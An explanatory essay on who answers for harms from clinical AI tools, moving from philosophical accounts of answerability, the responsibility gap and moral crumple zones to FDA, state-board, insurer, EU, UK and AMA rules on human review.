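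### Cause, duty, fault and answerability

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child, although he broke no rule and could not reasonably have prevented the death. Most of us would still expect him to apologise to the family and tell them what happened. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) takes up Maximilian Kiener's explanation of this case. According to Kiener, people who caused a harm and had a duty to prevent it are answerable for it, meaning they owe an explanation, even if they were not at fault.

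Kiener contrasts the driver with someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would expect to be behind it. That person had no duty to guard against breaking vases, so in Kiener's view they owe no explanation.

| Case | Caused the harm | Had a duty to prevent it | At fault | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver speeds home to watch football and hits someone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
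| A careful lorry driver hits a child | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone opens a door and breaks a hidden vase | Yes | No | No | No |

Many people would apologise for the vase anyway, so the distinction may be less sharp than Kiener suggests. But it fits medicine well, because a clinician's job includes a duty to protect patients. A doctor who misses an early skin cancer is not at fault if she did everything a competent colleague would have done, though she still has to explain to the patient what went wrong.

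A tool can cause harm, but on the usual view it has no duties and cannot be at fault. If it contributes to a missed diagnosis, any explanation has to come from a person or an organisation.

### An actor and a forum

An explanation is of little use to a patient if nobody can demand it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but one of his examples is a medical disciplinary tribunal that tries to establish how far a physician's own work met professional standards.

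Accountability requires only that consequences be possible. A tribunal that hears a doctor's explanation and approves of it has still held her to account. Consequences can also be informal, such as damage to a reputation, or come from someone other than the body hearing the account. An ombudsman who exposes a failure often cannot punish anyone, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister. If no consequences are possible, whoever is answering is only volunteering information and can stop when the questions become uncomfortable.

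For this reason, Bovens does not count transparency as accountability. A developer that publishes its tool's miss rate is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone, such as a regulator, can ask why the tool misses more cancers in women than in men, judge the answer and act on that judgment.

A system can perform perfectly without anyone being accountable for it. A tool could read 10,000 chest X-rays in a year and get every one right even if the hospital had put nobody in charge of it, the developer had gone out of business and no regulator had asked about it. Nobody would have to explain its results, and nobody would face consequences if half of them were wrong.

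These 10,000 patients have lost nothing medically. But nobody could have known in advance that the year would go so well, and confirming it afterwards requires someone to check the results. Patients can also want reasons for correct decisions. For example, a smoker with a persistent cough and a clear X-ray may reasonably ask why he isn't getting a CT scan.

Some of the value of accountability shrinks as errors become rarer. According to Bovens, one of its purposes is learning, because people who have to explain their failures have a reason to find better ways of working. If a tool never fails, there is little to learn this way. But accountability also limits what powerful organisations can do and gives people a place to voice their grievances after something has gone badly wrong, and a low error rate does neither.

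### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can properly be responsible for what some machines do. Traditionally, the operator is responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operator has control over a machine because its instructions describe what it will do.

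A machine that learns while in use doesn't fit this rule. Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation.

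Applied to medicine, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Clinicians who use an opaque learning system cannot control its output or know how it arrived at it.
3. The system's makers cannot do so either, because it follows rules that it learned and that they did not write.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible when its output harms a patient.

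The first premise is plausible for fault, because it would be unfair to blame someone for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. It is much less plausible for answerability, as the lorry driver example shows. Matthias mentions both kinds of responsibility, being able to explain one's conduct and being a fair target of blame, but he makes control a condition of both. If Kiener is right about the driver, the argument establishes at most a gap in fault.

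Not every such gap is a problem. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Medicine has many similar harms, such as a first, unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug. Showing that AI creates a troubling gap requires a further reason to think that somebody ought to answer for the harm.

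### What clinicians and developers can control

The second premise treats two kinds of control as one. A radiologist cannot control what the tool reports, but she decides whether to act on it when the tool is decision support, and Giubilini discusses only such cases. If she acts on a wrong output, she helps to cause the harm. She also has a professional duty to prevent it, so she is answerable on Kiener's conditions. She may have a very good answer, for example that the tool makes this diagnosis more reliably than she does. Giubilini argues that anyone who denies the gap must think a doctor's responsibility consists mainly in giving such answers, whether or not she is to blame. He does not claim that her being answerable disproves the gap.

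Doctors already often use treatments they don't fully understand. Daniel Tigard, another philosopher Giubilini discusses, points out that people's own decisions can be opaque to them, for instance when they have an unconscious bias. Matthias similarly observes in a footnote that humans invented examinations and psychological tests because we can't look into each other's heads. A hospital can likewise test software and tell the radiologist how often the software misses a cancer.

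Matthias does not think statistics solve the problem, because errors remain possible even if 97% of lifts work almost optimally. He is right that a radiologist cannot learn from a miss rate which patient's cancer the tool has missed. But she can use the rate to work out whether relying on the tool is reasonable, which is often what we want to know when we judge someone who took a risk. We don't blame a surgeon for a known complication that occurs in 2% of operations if the operation was worth that risk and she performed it well.

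The second premise is more convincing when the clinician has only formal control. A radiologist with three minutes for a difficult report can reject the tool's answer, but she may not have time to find out that it is wrong. If the tool is autonomous, no clinician decides anything about that patient. Matthias had this kind of case in mind, and his medical example was software that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. He dismissed the idea of having an expert check every diagnosis, because a clinic with an expert would not need the machine. Hospitals have since found other reasons to buy such software, mainly speed, so many tools are now used alongside an expert. But a hospital that wants to save a lot of time still has to cut back on checking.

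It may not be enough for a clinician to answer that she followed accepted practice. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) objects, according to Giubilini, that this answer assumes the practice is adequate. If every radiologist in a region spends three minutes on a report, any one of them can truthfully say she did what her colleagues do, but her patients may still have had poor care. Giubilini accepts that there might be a duty to give doctors more time and better resources, but it would fall on the health system and policymakers.

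The third premise is partly true. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) explain in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that programmers set a machine-learning system's goal and supply the data, but the rules develop inside the software. The programmers can check whether the system classifies known cases correctly without fully understanding how it does so. No developer could have predicted that a tool would miss a particular shadow in a particular patient's chest.

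Developers nevertheless control the training data, the threshold, the tests and what they tell customers about the tool's weaknesses. In the lung-cancer example, the makers designed the software to miss as few cancers as possible, which meant more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could and is therefore not responsible for the false alarms. Perhaps he did, but a healthy person who had needless treatment could still ask him to justify that choice, and he would be able to. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn customers about a machine's dangers.

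His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold. If an X-ray tool stays the same between updates, its developer can test each version before releasing it and is in a position much closer to that of an ordinary machine's maker.

Finally, people who each have too little control to be responsible for the whole outcome may still have enough to be responsible for part of it. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to work out who did what. Responsibility is then hard to find, but it may still exist. There is a true gap in fault only if everybody did their part properly, and an investigation has to establish that first.

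### Sharing responsibility and taking it

One response to the responsibility gap is to share responsibility among everyone who shapes the decision. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it is unjust to hold clinicians solely responsible, and that software companies should accept a share of the moral responsibility and of the costs if something goes wrong. The aim would be to compensate the patient and prevent further errors rather than to censure one person.

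Healthcare workers disagree about who should be responsible for decisions made with AI. In focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, one provider said that if a model breaks six months after it is installed and clinicians start prescribing the wrong thing, the health system that failed to monitor it is accountable too. Other participants thought providers should carry more of the responsibility because AI only supports their decisions, and some worried that sharing responsibility would leave patients unsure who was responsible for their care. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, a study of a heart-disease tool, most respondents wanted healthcare professionals to be fully responsible. Some cardiologists hesitated to accept full responsibility when the software was opaque, and mostly patients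 suggested sharing it.

Confusion over who is responsible is a serious worry. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who shared responsibility equally with developers had the lowest accuracy, although the difference from the control group could have been due to chance.

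Shared responsibility works better when each party has its own duty and answers fully for it: the developer for testing the tool, the hospital for the schedule and the monitoring, and the radiologist for her reading. If everyone is responsible only as a group, the patient has nobody in particular to talk to. The shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%, so a failure by the hospital need not make the radiologist less responsible for her own. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics in radiology and oncology, similarly recommends a written division of labour and logs that show who did what. The patient also needs one person to approach who can get answers from the others.

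Another reply is to accept that a gap can exist, because the usual rules may not identify anyone as responsible, and to ask someone to take responsibility anyway. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilisation". He was concerned with tragic choices, in which every option has a moral cost and somebody has to choose and live with the result. Lang and colleagues extend the idea to choices that clinicians make under uncertainty they cannot remove, such as a radiologist's decision to defer to an opaque tool. They want the main parties to assume responsibility together.

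For example, before a hospital stops having radiologists read half of its X-rays, its medical director could promise to answer personally for cancers that the software misses. When the first missed cancer comes to light, the software may have passed every test and the director may have done nothing wrong. She would still meet the patient, explain why no radiologist looked at the X-ray, go through the evidence behind that policy, and change the policy if necessary. This would give the patient most of what the lorry driver can give the child's family.

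Taking responsibility in this way has limits. Volunteering does not make the director guilty, and her apology should not protect a manager who ignored warnings about the software. Her promise means little unless she can change the policy and somebody can hold her to her word. Otherwise she is offering sympathy, which patients may appreciate, rather than accountability in Bovens's sense.

### Blaming the nearest human

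*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that people will blame someone too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage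 started the accident. The operators made the accident worse, but others had created the conditions that made their mistake seem sensible.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. News reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish notes that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's. Makers of radiology software similarly state in their instructions that the professional is responsible for every decision.

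The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who reported pain, and blame went to the software and its manufacturer. Elish thinks the technicians avoided blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, so it shows how a crumple zone can form but not how often one does. A radiologist is probably more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because she had the image in front of her and people can say she should have seen the shadow.

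The reply that the clinician still decides closes the responsibility gap by pointing to someone who may have had little real control. In theory, she can be answerable without being at fault, but a forum that can summon only her is likely to find her mistakes and miss everyone else's. A disciplinary tribunal for doctors can examine how carefully a radiologist read an image, but it may have no power over the manager who set her schedule or the company that wrote the software. The radiologist can then take too much of the blame while nobody else has to explain anything.

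### Who answers for the missed cancer

In the invented X-ray case, managers had shortened the reading time, the tool cleared the image, and the radiologist glanced at it and signed. Doctors found cancer fourteen months later.

| | Part in the miss | Duty | At fault if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Signed after a brief look | Read the image carefully | She could have looked longer, or never told anyone that she had too little time |
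| Hospital managers | Cut the reading time | Leave enough time for a real check | They knew, or should have found out, that the check had become too short |
| Developer | Supplied a tool that missed the shadow | Test the tool and disclose what it misses | It skipped relevant tests or hid a weakness |
| Tool | Reported the image as clear | None | Never |

A responsibility gap would arise only if all three human parties had acted properly. The case as described is closer to a moral crumple zone. The radiologist is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the report, but the managers' decision affected every report she signed that year. Her limited control reduces her fault but may not remove it, since she could have warned the managers that she was no longer reading the images properly.

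If no radiologist could have seen anything on the first image, the short schedule did not harm this patient. But the managers took a risk with everybody's X-rays, and they were lucky that it made no difference here. The patient is still owed an explanation, which should include that the reading was hurried.

If the hospital requires radiologists to use the tool, it has to justify relying on the tool and know how well it works on the hospital's patients, because the radiologist no longer makes that choice. She still answers for her own reading, but if she also has to write a justification whenever she disagrees with the tool, even more of the responsibility moves to the hospital. If the tool helps radiologists find more cancers, the hospital can justify requiring it, and might have more trouble justifying leaving it optional.

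In another version, the tool correctly marks a shadow as suspicious, and the radiologist overrides the warning. She had the information and the authority to prevent the harm, so it is harder to blame anyone else. But a wrong override is not always careless. If nine out of ten warnings are false alarms, she should reject most of them, and she will sometimes reject a correct one. A tribunal might accept her decision if she compared the image with an earlier one and took the shadow for an old scar. It should be less forgiving if she dismissed the warning without looking.

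Hospitals could easily judge a radiologist more harshly for wrongly overriding the software than for wrongly agreeing with it. A mistaken override leaves a clear record that the software was right and the doctor was wrong. When both miss a cancer, the doctor can cite the software's result in her defense. If a hospital investigates only overrides, its radiologists will learn that agreeing with the software is safer for them, and they will correct fewer of its errors.

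Finally, suppose that a junior doctor, rather than a tool, cleared the image, and the radiologist glanced at it and countersigned. Her position is almost the same, since she still relied on an adviser whose reasoning she could not see and had too little time to check. Yet hardly anyone would call this a responsibility gap, because the junior doctor also had a duty to the patient. A senior colleague can ask him what he looked at, and he may face consequences. He can answer for his part even though he may not know why he missed the shadow and may well be less accurate than the software.

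The comparison suggests that opacity matters less than Matthias thought. Replacing a human adviser with a tool leaves one person to answer for the reading instead of two, unless the developer or the hospital takes on the adviser's responsibility. A junior doctor can also become the crumple zone if his seniors blame him for a schedule they accepted.

### Could an AI be accountable?

A modern language model seems to meet some of Bovens's conditions. A tribunal could ask it why it cleared the image, get a fluent explanation, ask follow-up questions and judge the answers. But the explanation might not describe what led to the output, and the system is obliged to give one only in the sense that its developer built it to.

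Consequences are the bigger obstacle to holding AI responsible. Verdicchio and Perin argue that responsibility requires self-awareness, because a responsible agent has to recognise an action as its own, and sanctions only make sense for someone whom rules can motivate. In their view, AI systems lack self-awareness, so punishing one would be pointless. They also warn that if we treat software as responsible, the people who built and used it may escape responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom they criticise, disagree that moral agency requires a mind and hold that artificial agents can have a "mind-less morality".

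Bovens counts organisations as actors, so accountability as he defines it can't require self-awareness. But a hospital has money and a licence to lose, and staff who can speak for it and keep its promises, while an AI system today has none of these in its own right. A developer can retrain the system after an error, and it may then make fewer mistakes, so some of the learning that accountability is meant to encourage can happen without it. But the developer does the retraining, much as a laboratory recalibrates an analyser, and if a regulator withdraws the tool from the market, the company loses the income.

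The company can therefore be accountable even though its software cannot. According to Bovens, holding a whole organisation to account is also practical because the forum does not have to work out which employee did what. But individuals can hide behind the organisation, so a hospital or regulator may still want to know who decided to release a tool with a known weakness.

Whether a company is accountable depends on how severely the forum can penalize it. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that nobody can close the gap without taking on the big technology firms, such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". A fine that barely affects a company is a weak consequence, and so are damages that a contract caps at a few hundred dollars.

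The patient in the X-ray case also has no contract with the developer and probably doesn't know its name. The hospital has a contract and can demand test results, ask why the tool missed the shadow and stop paying for it. If the hospital never asks, the developer may not have to explain the missed cancer to anyone.

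## What medical regulators and professional bodies require of humans

Regulators can write product rules that require developers to disclose what a tool misses, rather than leaving hospitals to question them about a missed cancer. Other rules can require hospitals, doctors and health insurers to have a person review the tool's output. How far a rule protects patients depends on whom it binds. In the invented X-ray case, a rule that bound only the radiologist would not have changed her schedule.

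Rules also differ in force. Courts and government agencies can enforce a law. A licensing standard sets out what a medical board or council expects of the doctors it licenses, and a doctor who falls well short of it can lose the right to practise. Advice carries no penalty, although a tribunal may use it to judge what a careful doctor would have done. The same bodies often publish both standards and advice, so the two are easy to confuse. The College of Physicians & Surgeons of Manitoba (CPSM), for example, sets standards for doctors in the Canadian province, but its document on AI, *Advice to the profession*, expressly does not define a standard.

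### When a clinician's review replaces the regulator's

The FDA can require clearance or approval before a company sells a medical device in the United States, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that the software has to meet, all of them at once:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
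2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition allows a clinician's judgement to replace the agency's. If a doctor can see why the software suggests a drug and decide for herself whether it is right, nobody at the FDA has to examine the software first. But the condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, and doesn't require the doctor to review anything or her hospital to let her do so.

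The X-ray tool fails the first condition because it analyses an image, so it remains a device however carefully a radiologist checks it. A program that turns the radiologist's own written findings into a draft summary, with a suggested diagnosis, can avoid FDA oversight. The FDA treats nearly identical products differently in many of its examples. It does not plan to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but those rules apply in full if the software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

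The 24-hour version is different because a clinician making an urgent decision probably won't have time to review the reasons behind the advice. The FDA bases this on automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. This is the closest the US product rules come to protecting a reviewer's time, but those rules cover only time pressure from the urgency of the medical task. If a patient has had back pain for years, the way the clinic books appointments may still leave the doctor only four minutes to consider the software's advice. The developer doesn't set her schedule and may not know it.

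The FDA recommends that software developers tell doctors in plain language which patients the software is for, what data they used and how it performed in studies, including any groups in whom its performance varies or hasn't been tested. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. With this information, a doctor could tell whether a tool suits her patients, but not which of its recommendations are wrong.

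The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced the new version on 29 January. Lawyers disagree about how much changed. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the first revision incremental. But Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the changes as more than minor and calls it unusual that the agency did not ask for public comment. It quotes the FDA's commissioner, who wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the wording under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, and now considers urgency mainly under the fourth.

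Under the current guidance, software that gives a specific instruction, such as one diagnosis or one treatment, still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. This is reasonable, since adding bad options would help nobody. It also makes the doctor's check more important, because she can simply agree with a single recommendation instead of having to choose from a list.

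The four conditions are set by law, but the FDA's guidance explaining them is not binding. The word "should" in the guidance marks advice, so developers may find another way to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation.

### What US medical boards expect of a doctor

Because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, the state boards that license doctors are responsible for overseeing them. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) sets out the position of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents 71 boards. JD Supra describes the document as non-binding, but the boards can discipline doctors. The policy is still in the FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium*, which includes documents from May 2026.

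The Federation of State Medical Boards considers physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI and thinks boards should hold them accountable for any harm. Boards should look harder at tools that do more of what a doctor does, since these usually carry more risk. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Without a reason, following it may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A physician who departs from the recommendation should record the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly.

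This policy separates responsibility from performance. Suppose a doctor accepts every suggestion from an excellent tool without thinking, and all her patients recover. In the FSMB's view, she has still failed in her professional duty because she exercised no judgement. A board can't assess doctors by outcomes alone, even if this standard seems overly strict, because it has to distinguish those who had good grounds for relying on a tool from those who were lucky.

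The policy puts a somewhat greater burden on doctors who disagree with the software. It specifically instructs them to document their reasons, which should generally be that the AI's recommendation would not have met the standard of care. A doctor who thinks the AI's plan is acceptable but her own is slightly better may wonder whether that is enough. Doctors must also record how they used any AI output, so those who agree with it have some paperwork too. But if boards in practice ask mainly about departures from the AI's recommendations, doctors will have a reason to go along with the tool.

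For opaque tools, the FSMB expects "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI arrived at its output, rather than a step-by-step explanation. This could be hard to give honestly. A radiologist can explain why she relied on a tool by citing its record on similar patients, but she may only be able to guess what happened inside it. Her reason for relying on the tool is also more useful to a board, because it concerns her decision.

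Meeting these requirements takes time. If a doctor saw 20 patients a day, software made three recommendations for each patient, and she needed a minute to record how she used each recommendation, this would add an hour to her day, about four times what an AI scribe typically saves. She could let the scribe write these notes too, but she would have to check them. The FSMB warns that a physician will probably be accountable if an inaccurate AI-written record harms a patient. It also notes that inadequate records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

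The policy also recommends that hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools train physicians to use them, give them reports on how each tool performs and regularly review whether it works. Developers should build tools that a board can audit. But the FSMB says state medical boards regulate only the licensed physicians who use a tool, not the tool itself. A board can therefore discipline a radiologist who can't explain why she relied on the software, but has no comparable power over the hospital that never gave her the performance report. This can easily create a moral crumple zone, where the physician takes the blame for the hospital's failure, even though the policy makes the right recommendations for hospitals.

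Boards have been slow to take up AI, at least in public. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (BOC, 2026), a set of conference slides, reports that 24 of 63 medical and osteopathic boards had put AI on the agenda since 2023, based on a review of their public minutes. In May 2026 the FSMB announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly for tools that work with little or no physician supervision. The 2024 policy gives little guidance on such tools because it assumes that a physician is using them. Outside groups want the boards to move faster. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), 11 organisations urged the FSMB to get boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone has reviewed their safety and legality.

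### Who may refuse to pay for care

US states' firmest rules on human involvement apply to health insurers. An insurer may check whether care is medically necessary before or after a patient receives it, a process known as utilisation review. If the insurer decides the care is not necessary, it can refuse to pay, and some patients then go without.

California's law is the model for much of what followed. The state's code already left decisions about medical necessity to a licensed physician, or to another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *California SB 1120* (2024) added rules for the software used by health plans and the companies they hire. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that since 1 January 2025 an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical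 necessity. The decision must also rest on the patient's own records and not solely on group data.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a scan because patients of the same age and diagnosis rarely need one. In California, a qualified person must make the decision and can't base it on that group statistic alone. If the patient's notes mention new weakness in one leg, the reviewer must consider it. State agencies must also be able to inspect the tools, and insurers must periodically review them for accuracy, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

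Other states ask for different amounts of human judgement:

- In Nebraska, an algorithm may not be the sole basis for refusing care on grounds of medical necessity.
- In Arizona, the insurer's medical director has to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement. AMA's *State legislative update* notes that earlier drafts of the law focused on AI, while the final text prohibits relying solely on recommendations from any source.
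- Georgia will require a licensed healthcare provider to review and approve an AI's refusal, according to Holland & Knight.
- Indiana passed a law on downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* explains that a human employee or contractor must first have looked at the patient's medical record. This person does not have to be a physician.

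A law that prohibits only sole reliance on AI is easy to satisfy on paper, because the insurer can have someone click "confirm" after the software recommends refusal. Requiring independent medical judgement is better, since a reviewer who only clicks has not exercised any, but compliance is harder to prove. An insurer's doctor who has to review 120 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and an inspector who sees only her signature can't tell whether she judged the cases independently.

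RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026. Washington's took effect in June, Iowa's in July and Alabama's on 1 October. Colorado, Georgia and Utah follow on 1 January 2027, and Illinois on 1 January 2028. KFF counted eight states, and Indiana's downcoding law may account for the difference. According to the National Law Review, Utah's law will require whoever denies care for an insurer to use independent medical judgement, and insurers will have to tell the state's insurance department how they use AI in these reviews. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*, which covers AI in health care more broadly, counted more than 280 bills in 2026, of which 33 had become law in 22 states.

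The federal government has been less consistent. KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* reports that a December 2025 executive order is meant to override most state rules on AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so insurers still have to follow the state laws. Federal health officials, however, have supported human review. In June 2025 they obtained a public pledge from insurers covering nearly eight in ten Americans that medical professionals would review all clinical denials. NAIRO's *AI Position Paper*, from a trade body for companies paid to carry out such reviews, calls this a federal floor, but that overstates it because a pledge is not a law.

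These laws mostly cover refusals, not approvals. That makes sense, because a mistaken refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money. States have therefore required a human where an error would hurt patients most, rather than at every step. But the human may not help, because the reviewer works for the insurer or for a company the insurer pays. Even if she is independent of the software, she is not independent of the organisation that saves money when she agrees with the software's refusal.

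### What an overseer must be able to do under EU law

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, has the most detailed description of what human oversight should involve. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess before sale. This covers most software that reads scans. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

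- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires a hospital that deploys the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The hospital must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the tool works and keep its logs for at least six months.

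Together, the two articles require the developer to make it possible to reject the output and the hospital to choose someone with the authority to reject it. Both duties matter because an "override" button is of little use to a nurse whose manager has told her never to press it, and even a consultant with full authority would struggle to judge when to reject the output of software that hides its uncertainty. The US decision-support test covers only the developer's duty.

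The requirement to be aware of automation bias is probably the weakest. A radiologist can be aware of this bias and still miss a shadow that the software missed, just as physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. The law also has no provision on time. A patient's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the image, and a hospital could reply that it means technical help and a phone line to the developer. Nobody has had to settle this, because the duties do not yet apply.

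An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. European hospitals can therefore use a diagnostic tool for nearly two more years without meeting Article 26. The EU's existing device law and each country's rules for doctors apply in the meantime.

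### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The UK's medical radiation regulations require a human to sign every X-ray report but do not specify how long that person must look at the image.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses UK doctors, has no separate standard for AI. Its *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024, applies whatever tools doctors use, and the GMC tells doctors that they are responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Doctors also have a duty to speak up when inadequate equipment, resources, policies or systems put patients at risk. If the radiologist in the X-ray case had been practising in the UK, she would have had to raise the hurried schedule with her managers. The duty would have given her a professional reason to object, and perhaps some protection if they resented it, but her managers would still have decided the schedule.

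The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Hospitals have to follow the commission's recommendations only once the government or the regulator adopts them.

The World Health Organization published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* in 2021. Its first principle is to protect autonomy, which it takes to mean that humans should stay in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. It also suggests that everyone who develops or deploys a tool could share responsibility without anyone having to prove fault, so that responsibility isn't lost when many people are involved. This proposal is advisory and more ambitious than most national rules. The World Medical Association, which represents doctors internationally, takes the more familiar position that physicians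 remain ultimately responsible for patient care when they use AI, according to a summary of its webinars.

### The American Medical Association's answer, and its interest in it

The American Medical Association (AMA) has said more than most professional bodies about which decisions doctors should keep. Its policies don't bind anyone outside the organisation, but its members lobby for laws based on them. At its June 2026 meeting, the AMA adopted policies that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. It opposes letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace a physician's review of insurance coverage. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind each refusal, and to audit their tools every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. For decision-support tools, it wants standards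 that let physicians see the evidence behind a recommendation.

Auditing the tool after each change is one of the more useful demands, because a clinician who sees one case at a time can't tell that an update has made the tool worse.

In August the AMA published a broader statement. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians:

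1. Keep patients' trust by listening, explaining and deciding with them.
2. Use clinical judgement and be accountable for it.
3. Help decide how care changes and which work stays with physicians.
4. Make sure that hospitals and practices use technology safely, fairly and on good evidence.
5. Train future doctors, who should still have clinical expertise of their own.

In its framework, the AMA accepts that some of doctors' work will move to other staff, patients or technology. It thinks physicians should keep judgement and accountability, which it believes technology alone cannot provide. This division roughly matches the distinction between doing a task well and being accountable for it. But the AMA doesn't argue for this view in the framework or explain how a physician with 30 patients a day should carry out the five responsibilities. It acknowledges in *Defining the physician's role in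 the digital and AI era of medicine* that it has not yet prescribed detailed ways to put the framework into practice.

The AMA's most practical advice is for hospitals. In *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025), the AMA's Margaret Lozovatsky recommends that a health system establish which executives are accountable before it brings in AI, then set up committees to assess tools and involve the front-line staff who will use them. A hospital that did this would give the patient in the X-ray case someone besides the radiologist to talk to. The AMA has also published a report, *AI and the Practice of Medicine: Examining Accountability and Responsibility in the AI Era*. The AMA's October framework would assign responsibility partly by who had control and who knew the risks.

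The AMA represents a profession with a lot to lose if clinical decisions move to software, and a few of its members have been open about this. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), proposed in March, asks the organisation to draft model laws that would stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and would prevent the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The August framework is much milder, but it too would have physicians help define which responsibilities stay with physicians, and few professions would define them in a way that did much harm to their own interests.

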